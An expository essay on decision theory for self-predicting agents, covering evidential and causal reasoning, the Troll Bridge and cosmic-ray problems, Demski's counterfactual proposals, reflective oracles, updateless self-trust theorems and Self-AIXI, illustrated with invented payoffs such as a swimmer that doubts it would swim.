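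An evidentialist can ask how the agent came to be so sure that she would take $1. Let r be the probability of a ray, and x her probability of intending to take the $100. For small values of both, the probability that a ray has struck, given that she takes the $100, is about r/(x + r). Taking the $100 has the higher V if this probability is below 0.099, which happens when x is more than about 9.1 times r. If a ray strikes one agent in a million, x needs to be only about one in 100,000. An ordinary agent who likes money would set x far higher than that before deliberating.

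So only an agent who is almost certain of her choice falls into the trap, and an accurate record of a bad habit could make her that certain. The tickle defence doesn't help her. She knows that she wants money, which would be an innocent reason for taking $100. But she also knows that wanting money leads her to take $1, so if she took the $100, only the ray could explain it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an EDT agent's prior beliefs about what she will do can determine what she does. They credit the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with noticing in 1977 that such beliefs, when extreme, can make her do anything.

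### Whether deliberation leaves room for prediction

Spohn himself held that an agent should not assign probabilities to the acts she is choosing between. Isaac Levi defended the same position, which is known by the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction." Huttegger sets this debate aside and assumes that such probabilities make sense, but the cosmic ray case can hardly arise without them.

One argument against assigning probabilities to one's own actions assumes that a person's confidence shows in the bets she will accept. Suppose the chess player is offered a bet in which she stakes $90 and receives $100 if she sacrifices her queen. If the bet were about the weather, accepting it would suggest that she was at least 90% confident. But here she can accept, sacrifice the queen and gain $10. Whether she accepts depends on how much she prefers one move to the other, so the bet doesn't measure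 a prediction. Spohn and Levi also held that such probabilities would be useless, since an agent compares her options by what would happen if she took each one, not by how likely she is to take it.

Joyce replied in 2002 that Levi's argument relies on a faulty account of how to measure belief, since an agent may have a belief that a bet fails to reveal. He also argued that an agent's beliefs about her own decisions are self-fulfilling, which explains why they seem paradoxical but doesn't make them impossible. In a 2016 paper, *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Alan Hájek rebutted several of the main arguments that deliberation crowds out prediction. Wlodek Rabinowicz had examined Spohn's and Levi's arguments in 2002 and concluded, more cautiously, that deliberation may appear to crowd out self-prediction but need not do so.

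Accepting Levi and Spohn's ban would remove some of the troublesome cases but not all. The woman choosing between $1 and $100 could no longer be nearly certain of taking the $1 while she was still deciding, and the probabilistic agent at the bridge could not follow its chicken rule. But the proof-based agent doesn't use probabilities, so it would still stay off the bridge. The chess player could still base her pessimistic forecast on how often other players sacrifice, without any opinion about what she will do herself. The ban also would not prevent Procrastinate from predicting whether she will write her review, because she is not yet choosing whether to write it.

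### Why the defence fails at the bridge

Demski told the commenter who defended the bridge agent that his lengthy defences of EDT elsewhere cover the chess example but not Troll Bridge, though he did not go through them in that reply. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* he argues for EDT on the ground that, if an agent's estimate of what would happen if it took an action differs from its expectation conditional on taking that action, someone can sell it a set of bets that is sure to lose money. This gives him a reason not to switch to CDT, but he still thinks EDT agents do something silly at the bridge.

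The tickle defence supports his claim about the two cases. The chess player escapes the circular reasoning when she remembers that she has seen the mate, because this gives her an innocent reason for the sacrifice. The bridge agent knows even more about itself, including its probabilities, its utilities and every line of its code, but this doesn't help it. The proof supposes that PA has proved B, the sentence "if the agent crosses, U = −10". The agent knows that in that case it would never cross for the innocent reason that crossing had the higher expected value. It could cross only because of the chicken rule, which is the one reason that the troll punishes.

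If the agent did not know its own rule, the proof would stop at this step. The agent might then treat its crossing as the act of a sensible program that had weighed the risk, and cross. But it would avoid the proof's conclusion only because it did not know its own rule, and the tickle defence was meant to work best for agents that know themselves well.

Ratifiability gives the same answer. Once the agent has accepted B, staying looks better if it has decided to cross, so crossing is not ratifiable. If it has decided to stay, crossing is still worth −10, so staying is ratifiable. The chess player, by contrast, had two ratifiable choices if only off-form players slip, and could hope to find the better one.

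The woman who takes $1 would also have chosen better with a slightly different opinion of herself, but no prior opinion of itself would get the bridge agent to cross. Telling the agent more about itself will therefore not help, so an evidentialist who wants it to cross has to change how its expectations respond to a proof about its own act.

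## Counterfactuals learned from experience, and other repairs

Demski's own repair is to let the agent accept a proof about crossing without letting the proof determine whether it crosses. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he proposes that an agent keep two sets of expectations. One is the evidential value V(a). The other, written C(a) here, is what the agent thinks it would get if it did a, and it chooses using C(a). EDT makes C(a) and V(a) the same by definition. Demski wants them to be equal in every situation the agent actually encounters, but free to differ in situations it only supposes.

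### Expectations that do not follow proofs

The idea grew out of Eisenstat's view that Troll Bridge is an argument for CDT, broadly defined as any rule that uses something other than conditional expectations. Demski resisted this view for a long time because nobody could say what the correct counterfactuals about logic were. He eventually realised that Eisenstat wasn't claiming that correct ones existed. The axioms of probability only rule out incoherent combinations of beliefs, and leave open how likely rain is. A theory of counterfactuals could likewise set a few constraints and leave most counterfactuals to the agent's judgement.

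The main constraint is that counterfactuals must fit what happens when the agent acts. If an agent believes it would get 10 by crossing, and it crosses and gets −10, its belief was wrong. If it gets 10, C(cross) must move to 10. Philosophers have debated similar principles for ordinary speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* gives the example of a friend who says you would win if you bet on heads. You bet, the coin lands heads, and your friend claims to have been right. The claim seems fair, although the entry also discusses cases that count against the principle behind it.

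The argument at the bridge fails because a proof does not force the agent to lower C(cross). As before, let B be "if the agent crosses, U = −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves B.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. V(cross) is now −10, because the agent's probabilities follow proofs.
4. In the original argument, it follows that the agent would have stayed if it had compared values, so it must have crossed for a bad reason.
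5. But this agent compares C(cross) with C(stay), and these can still be 10 and 0. It may have crossed because crossing looked better.
6. That is a good reason, so the troll does nothing and U = 10.

PA therefore cannot derive B from "PA proves B", and Löb's theorem does not apply. Without a proof of B, V(cross) does not have to fall. Both expectations can be 10, so a bookmaker has no difference to exploit. They differ only at step 3, under a supposition that is never true.

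A troll could try to punish any agent whose C and V differ. But EDT agents do not cross either, so nobody should cross. Demski thinks not crossing then no longer seems like missing an easy 10.

He had considered a simpler repair, in which the agent follows logic only loosely and so never becomes fully certain of B. This might work, but it seemed unprincipled to him. Following logic more closely normally protects an agent from losing bets, and he could find no reason to follow it less closely here except that the agent would otherwise fail.

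### The dispute about ignoring a proof

Chantiel, the commenter who had suggested that crossing despite a proof might count as a "dumb reason", later attacked Demski's repair in *All of Chantiel's Comments + Replies*. Chantiel first tried to rebuild the Löbian argument using Demski's requirement that counterfactuals match reality. Suppose PA proves B and the agent crosses anyway, expecting 10. Then its counterfactuals do not match reality, which is a bad reason to cross, so the bridge blows up.

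Demski replied that this assumes what it has to show. To say that the agent's expectation does not match reality, one must already know that crossing yields −10. But the argument supposes only that PA *proves* that crossing yields −10, and is meant to establish from this that it actually does.

Chantiel conceded the error but was still worried. In the hypothetical situation, the agent has decided to cross and has proved that crossing yields −10, yet it expects more than −10. Chantiel questioned whether the agent's counterfactuals could be trusted anywhere else if it can ignore conclusive evidence here.

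Demski accepted the description and called it "precisely the sacrifice I'm making". He argued that every solution must make this sacrifice somewhere, because an agent whose expectations always follow entailment will fail at the bridge. He called the agent's expectation "wrong in logic" but did not accept that it would be wrong in reality. If the agent had crossed many similar bridges and got 10 each time, its expectation would have an excellent record, and the example would be evidence that entailment is a bad guide to what actions bring about. The five-and-ten problem supports the same conclusion, because a valid proof leads the agent there to take the smaller bill.

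He also pointed out that an agent of this kind never finds the proof it is accused of ignoring. It only has to be *disposed* to cross if it found the proof. Chantiel's worry is therefore about a disposition. A disposition to disregard proofs could still matter in other problems, and Demski has no general account of when an agent should have it.

### What restrains beliefs about acts never taken

An agent can test C(cross) by crossing, but if it never crosses, the rule that counterfactuals must fit what happens does not constrain C(cross). One commenter on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* gave the example of an agent that firmly believes crossing is worth −10. The agent never crosses, so nothing refutes this belief. The belief may even be right, since an agent that crossed against its own expectations would be crossing for a bad reason. Demski had shown that an agent may rationally cross,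 but not that refusing is irrational. He agreed that his theory makes crossing permissible and that he had no proposal for ruling out refusal.

The problem also arises for an agent that tries both options. Demski considers a repeated Newcomb's Problem in which the small box always holds $1. The big box holds $10 only if a perfect predictor foresaw that the agent would take just that box. The agent has two hypotheses. The physical hypothesis is that the contents don't depend on its choice, so taking both boxes always gives $1 more than taking only the big one. The logical hypothesis is that taking only the big box gives $10 and taking both gives $1. The table shows what each hypothesis implies after a round.

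| | After taking one box and getting $10 | After taking both and getting $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical: one box is worth | 10 | 0 |
| Physical: both boxes are worth | 11 | 1 |
| Logical: one box is worth | 10 | 10 |
| Logical: both boxes are worth | 1 | 1 |

In each column, the two hypotheses agree about the act the agent took and disagree only about the act it didn't take. So no round can refute the physical hypothesis, even though the agent gets $10 every time it takes one box and $1 every time it takes both. Demski regards this as a failure to learn. He suspects that a logical inductor starting with the physical hypothesis could keep it forever, but he left this for others to check, and one commenter doubted it.

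His preferred remedy treats C(a) as the price of a bet that is cancelled and refunded if the agent does not do a. The physical hypothesis would then gain nothing from its claims about acts the agent does not take, and would lose money if it kept overpricing the act the agent does take.

Ordinary conditional bets are already refunded in this way, but they do not help at the bridge. A bookmaker builds such a bet from two parts: a bet that the agent will cross and get 10, and a hedge that pays if it does not. Once PA proves B, the first part is worthless and the price of the whole bet falls to zero. Demski suggests selling the two parts as a single contract that traders cannot split, and settling it only after the agent acts. A trader who relied on the proof and bet on an explosion would then profit only if the agent crossed and the bridge blew up. Demski admitted this "sounds like a huge hack",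 and he has not built a working version. He thinks it would still need the chicken rule, but that the agent could also cross because the contract's price was favourable, which would be enough to stop the Löbian argument.

Refunds help only if the agent sometimes takes each act. Demski would let the agent experiment when the information seems valuable enough, but would not force it to explore, because an agent that tries everything will eventually press a button that destroys the world. If C(cross) and V(cross) kept disagreeing, a patient agent that did not fear disaster would cross repeatedly to find out which was right. An agent that did fear disaster might never cross, and so never find out whether its fear was justified.

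The same commenter also doubted that separating C from V would stop the troll for long. Suppose the agent derives its counterfactuals using a reasoning system X. A new troll could blow up the bridge if X is inconsistent. If X resembles PA closely enough, one can repeat the original proof inside X, and the agent again refuses to cross. Demski called this "a serious concern". He can avoid it by making X so weak that it proves almost nothing about counterfactuals. But depending on its starting beliefs, an agent that learns its counterfactuals may learn to reason about them logically and become vulnerable again.

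### Stopping before the proof, or forgetting it

Chantiel had first proposed a simpler solution. A person facing the troll might think, "I'm generally reasonable, so I'll probably be fine", and cross without thinking any further. The person has a reason to stop thinking there, because they know that more thought would lead some agents to refuse to cross.

Chantiel suggested building this into an artificial agent by giving it an extra action, "stop thinking about this", which it would regularly consider taking. The agent might then see that a line of thought was dangerous before reaching the harmful conclusion. This might also disrupt the proof, because an agent that crosses may have done so because it avoided that line of thought, not because its logic or its chicken rule went wrong. Chantiel acknowledged that someone might find another proof that applied to such an agent.

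Demski's first objection was that an ordinary EDT agent cannot compare its expectations until it has finished calculating them. The proposal therefore needs a theory of agents whose beliefs improve as they think, such as logical inductors, but the early beliefs of such agents can be almost anything. The agent has to think long enough for its beliefs to become reasonable, yet stop before it finds the proof, which is short. And if it wrongly decides that some line of thought is harmful, it will never follow that line and discover its mistake.

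Chantiel's other suggestion was to let the agent keep thinking and return to its earlier beliefs if the result was harmful. It would then mark the line of reasoning that led to the proof as forbidden and explore others. The agent needs a carefully chosen rule for going back, because an agent that erased every thought that lowered its expected utility would be deluding itself. Chantiel hoped that the agent could use its ordinary decision procedure to choose a good rule before it found the proof.

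An agent that restored its earlier state exactly would have the same thoughts again, so it must keep some record of what to avoid. Demski argued that this record contaminates the restored state, because the agent may notice that it is taking an unusual path and work out why. If it avoids this by using only information it had before the harmful thought, it must again decide in advance when to stop.

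Even perfect forgetting can be harmful. In Demski's example, a powerful predictor rewards one act and punishes all others, but only if the agent realises that the predictor is doing this. An agent that realises it and then erases the thought has already triggered the scheme but no longer knows which act to choose, so it acts as it normally would and is punished.

### Asking an oracle instead of searching for proofs

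A third approach replaces the proof search with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions such as "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", even when the program itself consults the oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, which lets it avoid paradoxes. For example, a program that queries the oracle about its own output and then does the opposite will output 0 and 1 half the time each, which is consistent with the oracle's random answers.

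An agent can use the oracle to compare the expected value of each act, conditional on taking that act. If the agent also explores occasionally, these values are always defined. A counterfactual is then an ordinary conditional expectation about a slightly random agent. No step depends on what PA proves, so Löb's theorem cannot make the agent refuse.

But we can still set a troll that blows up the bridge when the agent crosses to explore. Suppose, as before, that the agent explores on 2% of rounds and crosses on half of those. On the other 98% it asks the oracle and crosses with probability c. Then:

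V(cross) = (0.98c × 10 − 0.01 × 10) / (0.98c + 0.01)

Staying is worth 0. If c = 1, crossing is worth about 9.8, so the oracle recommends crossing. If c = 0, crossing is worth −10, so it recommends staying. Both values of c are self-consistent. So is c = 0.0102, because crossing is then worth 0, the same as staying, and the oracle can answer at random.

The refusal to cross is no longer a theorem, but it remains a possible answer, as it was for the skilled chess players. The definition of a reflective oracle does not determine which answer the agent gets. Making exploration rarer does not rule out refusal. When c = 0, every crossing is exploratory, so V(cross) is −10 however seldom the agent explores. But rarer exploration moves the tipping point closer to zero, so a very small tendency to cross deliberately would make crossing look good.

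### Supposing that one has different code

*Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, a 2020 post by Jessica Taylor, questions whether an agent should suppose anything impossible. A robot with source code A does X, and later runs A and finds that it outputs X. Supposing that the robot had done Y then means supposing a contradiction. On the orthodox account that Williamson describes in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, every counterfactual that starts from an impossibility is true. It would therefore be true that the robot would have been richer if it had done Y, and also true that it would have been poorer.

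Taylor's first alternative is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. Before the robot acts, it does not know what it will do, so it can work out what follows from each act and choose. Once it knows that it does X, every claim of the form "if I do Y, then ..." about a different act Y is trivially true and no longer useful. An observer with more computing power, who already knows the robot's act, therefore cannot use the robot's conditionals to judge whether it chose well. The robot may also become sure of its act too early and be misled by a spurious proof. Taylor thinks this approach probably needs the chicken rule, and admits that Troll Bridge is then a problem.

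The second alternative, which Taylor prefers, is for the robot to conclude that if it had done Y, its code would not have been A, and it would have seen different code when it looked. This is close to Schwarz's suggestion that an agent should suppose itself to be the kind of agent who makes a given choice. The supposition involves no contradiction, since other programs do output Y, and a proof that A outputs X no longer interferes with the robot's reasoning about Y. Taylor concludes that the chicken rule is unnecessary. The drawback is that the robot's choice has implications for the past, because its programmers must have written the different code.

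Whether the bridge holds depends on which other code the agent imagines. It holds if the agent imagines a program that weighed the risk and crossed. It also holds against the original troll if the agent imagines its own program with the line "cross this bridge" added, because PA is still consistent. But Taylor concedes that many such edits are "stupid", and a stricter troll could punish them. An agent that supposed its own code was stupid would be reasoning very much like the disputed inference. Taylor also notes a resemblance to EDT and the Smoking Lesion, since on this view a choice reveals what sort of agent one is.

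Demski objected in the comments that a world in which the agent has different code may differ from ours in other ways too. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between going left for 10 and going right for 5. To consider going right, it has to imagine having code that goes right despite everything it has learned. It might imagine code with a built-in exception, such as "go right if at most a tenth of my turns so far have been to the right". If a tenth of the worlds that contain such programs also give unusually high rewards, the agent may find one in which going right looks very good. Each time its share of right turns falls to a tenth, it goes right again. It would average 9.5 per turn and never learn to go left every time. Demski admitted that he was "playing fast and loose" with how such an agent would reason. Taylor replied that these worlds are strange, but less strange than a world in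 which a program that maximises utility chooses the worse option.

Demski also mentioned Troll Bridge as a reason to reject Taylor's first alternative, which relies on conditionals like "If I cross, then U = −10". Conditional probabilities, on the usual ratio definition, follow proofs too closely to do better. He claimed that an agent could escape both this problem and the five-and-ten problem by treating conditional probability as a basic notion, as the philosopher Alan Hájek has urged, instead of defining it by the ratio. A year later, he proposed refundable contracts in an attempt to explain how that could work.

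Another commenter on *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* recommended editing the agent's beliefs before it supposes anything. To ask whether the floor would have been wet if a vase had not broken, one first deletes the fact that the vase broke, along with whatever implies it. This avoids the contradiction, but someone has to decide what to delete, and the commenter was happy to leave that to the designer. For the bridge agent, the designer would have to choose between keeping the agent's rule and keeping the facts about PA.

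### When an agent endorses its later choices

The chess player who rejects a winning sacrifice does not trust herself to play the rest of the game well, and would program her later moves if she could. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define an agent as trusting another agent, or its own later self, if it would not prefer to modify the other's choices when given the chance. They ask when an agent trusts itself in this sense.

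Earlier work studied agents that had to prove that their successors would act well, and Löb's theorem was an obstacle to such proofs. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, and *Understanding Trust* builds on this. His observation does not help the probabilistic agent at the bridge, because that agent's probabilities follow whatever PA proves.

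The agents in the paper use updateless decision theory (UDT), which recommends the act the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning anything. Suppose a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, so a UDT agent pays even after seeing heads.

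An agent using UDT 1.1, one version of the theory, chooses a complete policy at the start, with an act for every possible observation. Demski and colleagues prove that in a fair world, where the agent's payoff depends only on its outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself. For any policy that includes self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it, and by fairness the two are equally good. The researchers find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes every choice in a single calculation, so there is no later self for it to trust or distrust.

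UDT 1.0 chooses one act at a time and can be uncertain about its other choices, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and is told to choose a second time. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other choice is green with probability g, regardless of what it presses now, then green is worth 10g and red is worth 5(1 − g), so it presses red if g is below one third. Always pressing red is therefore self-consistent, even though always pressing green pays twice as much and the agent would gladly reprogram its other self to press green.

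To get a theorem for UDT 1.0, the paper first assumes that no such traps exist. The agent then never strictly prefers to modify itself, but Demski and colleagues call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because it comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. Their third theorem replaces it with five assumptions:

- A self-modification changes only one other choice, and does not trigger further modifications.
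- Forcing a choice has the same expected value as making that choice anyway.
- The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know what it will choose.
- It is certain that the act UDT 1.0 selects on its own is also the one that belongs to the best pair of acts.
- It expects at least as much from "whatever act turns out to be best" as from the best act it can name.

The proof starts from the fact that forcing a later choice is worth no more than the best pair of acts. The last assumption implies that the agent expects at least that much if it leaves the later choice open and then chooses the act in the best pair. The two assumptions before it imply that the agent will choose that act anyway, so it gains nothing by forcing the choice.

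Demski and colleagues present their results as sketches and list serious limitations. They call the restrictions on self-modification severe, and they compare the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, which a real player with limited time cannot do. They offer only conjectures for agents that are still working out the consequences of their beliefs.

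The theorem shows that an agent with enough confidence in its later choices has no reason to override them, but the agent has to get that confidence from somewhere else. If the chess player expects to bungle the mate, she does not expect her later moves to be as good as the best ones she can name, so the theorem does not apply to her and gives her no reason to trust herself. The theorem also does not settle what happens at the bridge, because a fairness assumption is meant to exclude a troll that punishes an agent for how it thinks.

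## Agents that predict their own later choices

An agent might learn to trust itself from experience. It can observe its own choices, much as Procrastinate can count her finished reviews, and adjust its forecast to match. But its record covers only the situations it has been in, and an agent that distrusts itself may avoid situations in which it would have done well.

### Sink or swim

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes an agent that wants to get from one island to another, but would much rather stay where it is than drown. It is an excellent swimmer, but after jumping into the water it could choose to sink. If the agent is unsure whether it would choose to swim, it may never jump, even though jumping in and swimming is the obvious plan.

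Some invented payoffs show how little doubt this takes. Let arriving be worth 1, staying 0 and drowning −10. If q is the probability that the agent swims once it has jumped, then jumping is worth

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−10) = 11q − 10

and it pays only if q is above 10/11, or about 0.91. An agent with q at 0.8 values jumping at −1.2 and stays. It will stay tomorrow as well, because a day on the beach tells it nothing about what it does in the water.

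The swimmer's forecast is wrong, because once in the water it would compare 1 with −10 and swim. Procrastinate also turned down the first step of the best plan, but she was right about what she would do next. The chess player's circle was different because skilled players made their own pessimism accurate by declining the sacrifice. The swimmer's refusal leaves its pessimism inaccurate but keeps the agent from finding out. The case doesn't depend on how the agent supposes its acts, since a CDT agent with q at 0.8 also stays.

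Good choices elsewhere may help, depending on what the agent thinks might be wrong with it. Suppose it thinks two hypotheses are equally likely, that it always takes the better of two options and that it picks at random. Then q is 0.75. Each good choice on land doubles the odds in favour of the first hypothesis, because a random chooser chooses well only half the time. After two good choices q is 0.9, still slightly too low for the agent to jump. After three it is about 0.94, and the agent jumps.

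If the random chooser is replaced with one that chooses well on land but always sinks in water, both hypotheses predict the same behaviour on land, so a thousand good choices there leave the odds unchanged. The agent will then jump only if it started with odds of more than 10 to 1 against being the kind that sinks.

### Planning every act or forecasting the rest

The swimmer's trouble comes from treating its next choice as something to predict. It could instead have planned both steps at once.

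To study this sort of planning, Everitt and colleagues extend EDT and CDT to agents that alternate between acting and observing, and that choose a policy, a rule giving an act for every possible history. CDT has only one natural extension, but EDT has two, because the agent can treat either its next act or its whole policy as evidence. An agent may also plan an act and then change its mind when the time comes. Everitt and colleagues attribute this to bad planning, in which the agent wrongly predicts its own acts. An agent that always looks ten steps ahead can make this mistake, because its horizon moves forward with each step. Everitt and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the agent's lifetime in advance and calculating values recursively.

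AIXI is a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could produce, favours the simpler ones, updates on what it observes, and searches all possible futures for the best policy. No computer could run it, but researchers use it as a standard. *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, a 2023 paper by Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, introduced a counterpart called Self-AIXI, which plans only its next action. Self-AIXI also has hypotheses about its own policy, which it updates by observing its own actions. It then chooses the action it expects to turn out best, assuming it will later behave as it predicts.

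Write r for the next reward and γ for the discount factor, a number below 1 by which the agent multiplies rewards for each step of delay. AIXI values an act a at

Q*(a) = expected value of [r + γ × (the highest Q* among the next acts)]

while Self-AIXI values it at

Q(a) = expected value of [r + γ × (the average Q of the next acts)]

where the average weights each next act by the probability that the agent will take it. AIXI therefore counts being in the water as worth 1, and Self-AIXI counts it as worth 11q − 10.

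Planning takes a lot of computation, and a pure planner has to start again after every observation. An agent can save some of this work by predicting its own choices. Successful game-playing programs such as MuZero do this by training a network to predict the moves their search will pick. Catt and colleagues compared small approximations of the two agents, and the Self-AIXI version did better in three environments and equally well in the other two.

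Self-AIXI also tends to improve as it learns to predict its own choices. The act it picks is always at least as good, by its own estimate, as the average act it expected to take. When it sees itself choosing slightly better than predicted, it raises its forecast and then improves on the new one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes how this lengthens the agent's foresight. Once the agent has learned to predict that it plans one step ahead, adding another step of planning makes it in effect a two-step planner, and so on. The swimmer does not improve this way, because it never sees itself choose in the water.

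### A condition that assumes the answer

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI if it meets a condition they call "sensible off-policy". The condition concerns the agent's shortfall, which is the value of the best policy from a given point on minus the value of what the agent expects to do from there. The average shortfall after whichever acts would make it largest may exceed the average shortfall after the acts the agent takes only by a factor smaller than 1/γ.

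Suppose the swimmer can jump on any day and has come to predict that it will always stay. It receives 1 on the step when it swims, or −10 on the step when it sinks.

- After another day on the beach, the best policy is worth γ, because the agent would jump now and collect 1 a step later. The agent expects 0, so its shortfall is γ.
- After a jump, the best policy is worth 1 and the agent expects 11q − 10, so its shortfall is 11 × (1 − q).

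The condition requires 11 × (1 − q) to be less than γ × 1/γ, which is 1. So q must be above 10/11, the threshold above which the agent would have jumped anyway. In this example, the condition rules out any self-distrust large enough to change the agent's choice.

Wyeth makes the same complaint more generally: the condition essentially assumes the conclusion. It requires you to know that you would swim if you jumped, although you have never jumped. Catt and colleagues had conjectured that the condition holds except in some exotic cases. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues note in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024) that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments. Meulemans and colleagues report that it fails for the mixtures of all programs, weighted by simplicity, that agents like AIXI use.

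### What a self-predicting agent learns

The proof had another gap, which later work has closed. Self-AIXI can learn to predict itself only if its true policy is among its hypotheses. Catt and colleagues assumed that it was, but did not describe a set of hypotheses for which this is true. Such a set is hard to find, because an agent that reasons about every program of some kind is usually too complex to be a program of that kind. For example, AIXI considers every computable environment but is not itself computable.

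Wyeth and colleagues find a suitable set by giving all the programs access to a reflective oracle, the imaginary device that answers questions about programs that consult it. They prove that Self-AIXI's own policy is then among those it considers. Because Self-AIXI gives its true policy some probability from the start, standard theorems about Bayesian learning imply that its predictions of its own actions become accurate.

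Meulemans and colleagues get a similar result for an agent that doesn't separate itself from its surroundings. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including both what the agent does and what happens to it. They build a set of universes that includes the agent's own in two ways. One version uses a reflective oracle, and the other uses an oracle they designed to answer questions about the agent's predictions. The second version allows only a limited number of questions per action, so its agents can't plan infinitely far ahead.

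These results concern what the agent predicts along the history that actually occurs, and they put almost no limit on its beliefs about acts it never takes. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any deterministic policies, however bad, there are beliefs that make each agent's policy its best response and that nothing that happens will ever contradict. They call this a subjective equilibrium, following the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. For example, an agent might believe that any departure from its routine would be a catastrophe, and so never depart from it.

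The theorem shows that such beliefs exist, but not that an agent with sensible starting beliefs would end up with them. Still, it shows that self-trust would not be enough. A swimmer certain that it would swim might stay ashore all its life because it wrongly feared sharks. In the repeated games that Kalai and Lehrer first studied, such mistakes do no lasting harm because each player knows its payoffs and sees every move, but this guarantee fails when agents have to learn their payoffs.

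The usual remedy is to experiment. Wyeth and colleagues recommend Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one of its hypotheses at random, weighted by probability, and for a while follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Such an agent will sooner or later act on the hypothesis that there are no sharks. But Catt and colleagues mention that in worlds where some mistakes are fatal, agents that meet the strictest standards of eventual optimality are certain to die.

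### Checking the choices that the agent never reaches

The swimmer can keep its false belief because its forecast is checked only against the choices it makes on the beach. Suppose we also require the forecast to be right about choices the swimmer doesn't reach. It would swim if it were in the water, so a correct forecast has q = 1. Jumping is then worth 1, and the swimmer jumps.

The argument works for any finite problem in which the agent remembers everything it has seen and done, keeps the same goals, and really does control its acts:

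1. At the last choice there is nothing left to forecast, so the agent takes the best act.
2. At the choice before that, a correct forecast says that it will take the best act at the end. It therefore values each option at the most that it could lead to, and chooses correctly.
3. The same reasoning applies to every earlier choice, back to the first.

Sophisticated choosers predict their own later choices and use those predictions to decide what to do now. This is backward induction with a single player. If their preferences never change, choosing one act at a time gives the same result as planning all the acts in advance.

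The check does not rule out Procrastinate's refusal. If she accepted, she would prefer to do something else on the evening the review was due, so her forecast is correct even though she will never face that choice, having refused. The check also does not resolve the chess player's circular reasoning, because she doesn't know whether a skilled or an unskilled player will make her later moves.

If a problem has no end, the argument has no last choice to start from, and an agent can keep distrusting herself even when every choice is checked. Suppose a runner will get 10 if she never stops, and nothing otherwise. The effort of each stage is a small loss to her, and these losses add up to 1 over an endless run. If she believes at every stage that she would stop at the next one, she expects to gain nothing from the effort of going on, so she stops. Since she would do so at every stage, her forecast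 is correct at each one, yet she gives up a net gain of 9. The example requires a prize that she can't earn in any finite number of stages. If rewards come at definite times and the agent discounts them, sufficiently distant stages hardly matter and the argument works again.

### A theorem about self-trust and the gap in its proof

An agent that passed this check at every choice would have nothing more to learn about itself. Wyeth tried to show that a weaker condition is enough, namely that the agent is nearly certain it will keep choosing as it does now.

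Self-reflective AIXI uses a reflective oracle and a single set of hypotheses covering both its acts and its observations. Like Self-AIXI, it chooses one act and forecasts the rest. The proposed theorem concerns a deterministic environment. For any ε > 0, there is supposed to be a δ > 0 such that an agent gets within ε of the best possible value if it gives probability at least 1 − δ to the truth about its environment and its own policy. Wyeth sums up the idea as "If you are locally optimizing and expect to continue, you are nearly globally optimal." The agent would only have to believe that it will keep using the same decision rule, and the quality of its later choices would follow from that instead of being assumed.

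Wyeth has since added a notice that the theorem is broken. The proof assumes that an agent nearly certain about itself can't greatly undervalue any act, but it can undervalue an act it never takes. Wyeth thinks the theorem might hold with a special kind of reflective oracle, but doubts that it is true as stated.

The swimmer example shows how the proof goes wrong. The swimmer gives probability 0.999 to the hypothesis that it stays on the beach, and 0.001 to the hypothesis that it jumps and then sinks. To evaluate jumping, it adds "I jump" to its beliefs. This rules out the first hypothesis and leaves only the second, so it values jumping at −10 and stays. It was correctly 99.9% certain that it would stay, but all of that probability was on a hypothesis it had to discard to evaluate jumping. The agent that takes $1 because it thinks only a cosmic ray could make it take $100 makes the same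 mistake.

Causal supposition would get the swimmer across. Suppose its main hypothesis is the complete policy "stay on the beach, but swim if you are ever in the water". A CDT agent keeps the probability of this policy at 0.999 when it considers jumping, so jumping is worth 11 × 0.999 − 10, or 0.989. It therefore jumps and swims, even though it expected to stay on the beach.

The choice between these two calculations arises in the mathematics of Self-AIXI. One formula in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* omits the update on the act being considered. Wyeth and colleagues point out that an agent using this formula would choose each act by something like CDT, whereas Self-AIXI is meant to follow EDT. They treat the omission as a slip because it is inconsistent with the rest of that paper, but it would determine whether an agent in the swimmer's position ever leaves the island.

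### The robot that always plans to behave

Despite the trouble that forecasting causes, Wyeth argues against going back to planning every act, because some agents ought to distrust themselves. In Wyeth's example, a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site where some rooms are so radioactive that they flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. AIXI would never learn to keep out of these rooms, because it plans its own acts and doesn't predict them. Each time, it would go back in, planning to behave properly.

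To put invented numbers on this, suppose that cleaning such a room is worth 5, that misbehaving in it costs 20, and that the robot has misbehaved on six of its ten visits. A planner assumes that it will carry out its plan, and values entering at 5. A forecaster that goes by its record gets

0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−20) = −10

and stays outside. It rejects an act because it would probably act badly afterwards, as the swimmer does, and it is right.

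Wyeth and Hutter had earlier designed a version of AIXI that infers which actions it actually performed and treats any difference from its intended actions as an effect of the environment. Self-reflective AIXI needs no such addition. It learns from its actual actions, whatever produced them, and takes the best action it can when its choice still makes a difference.

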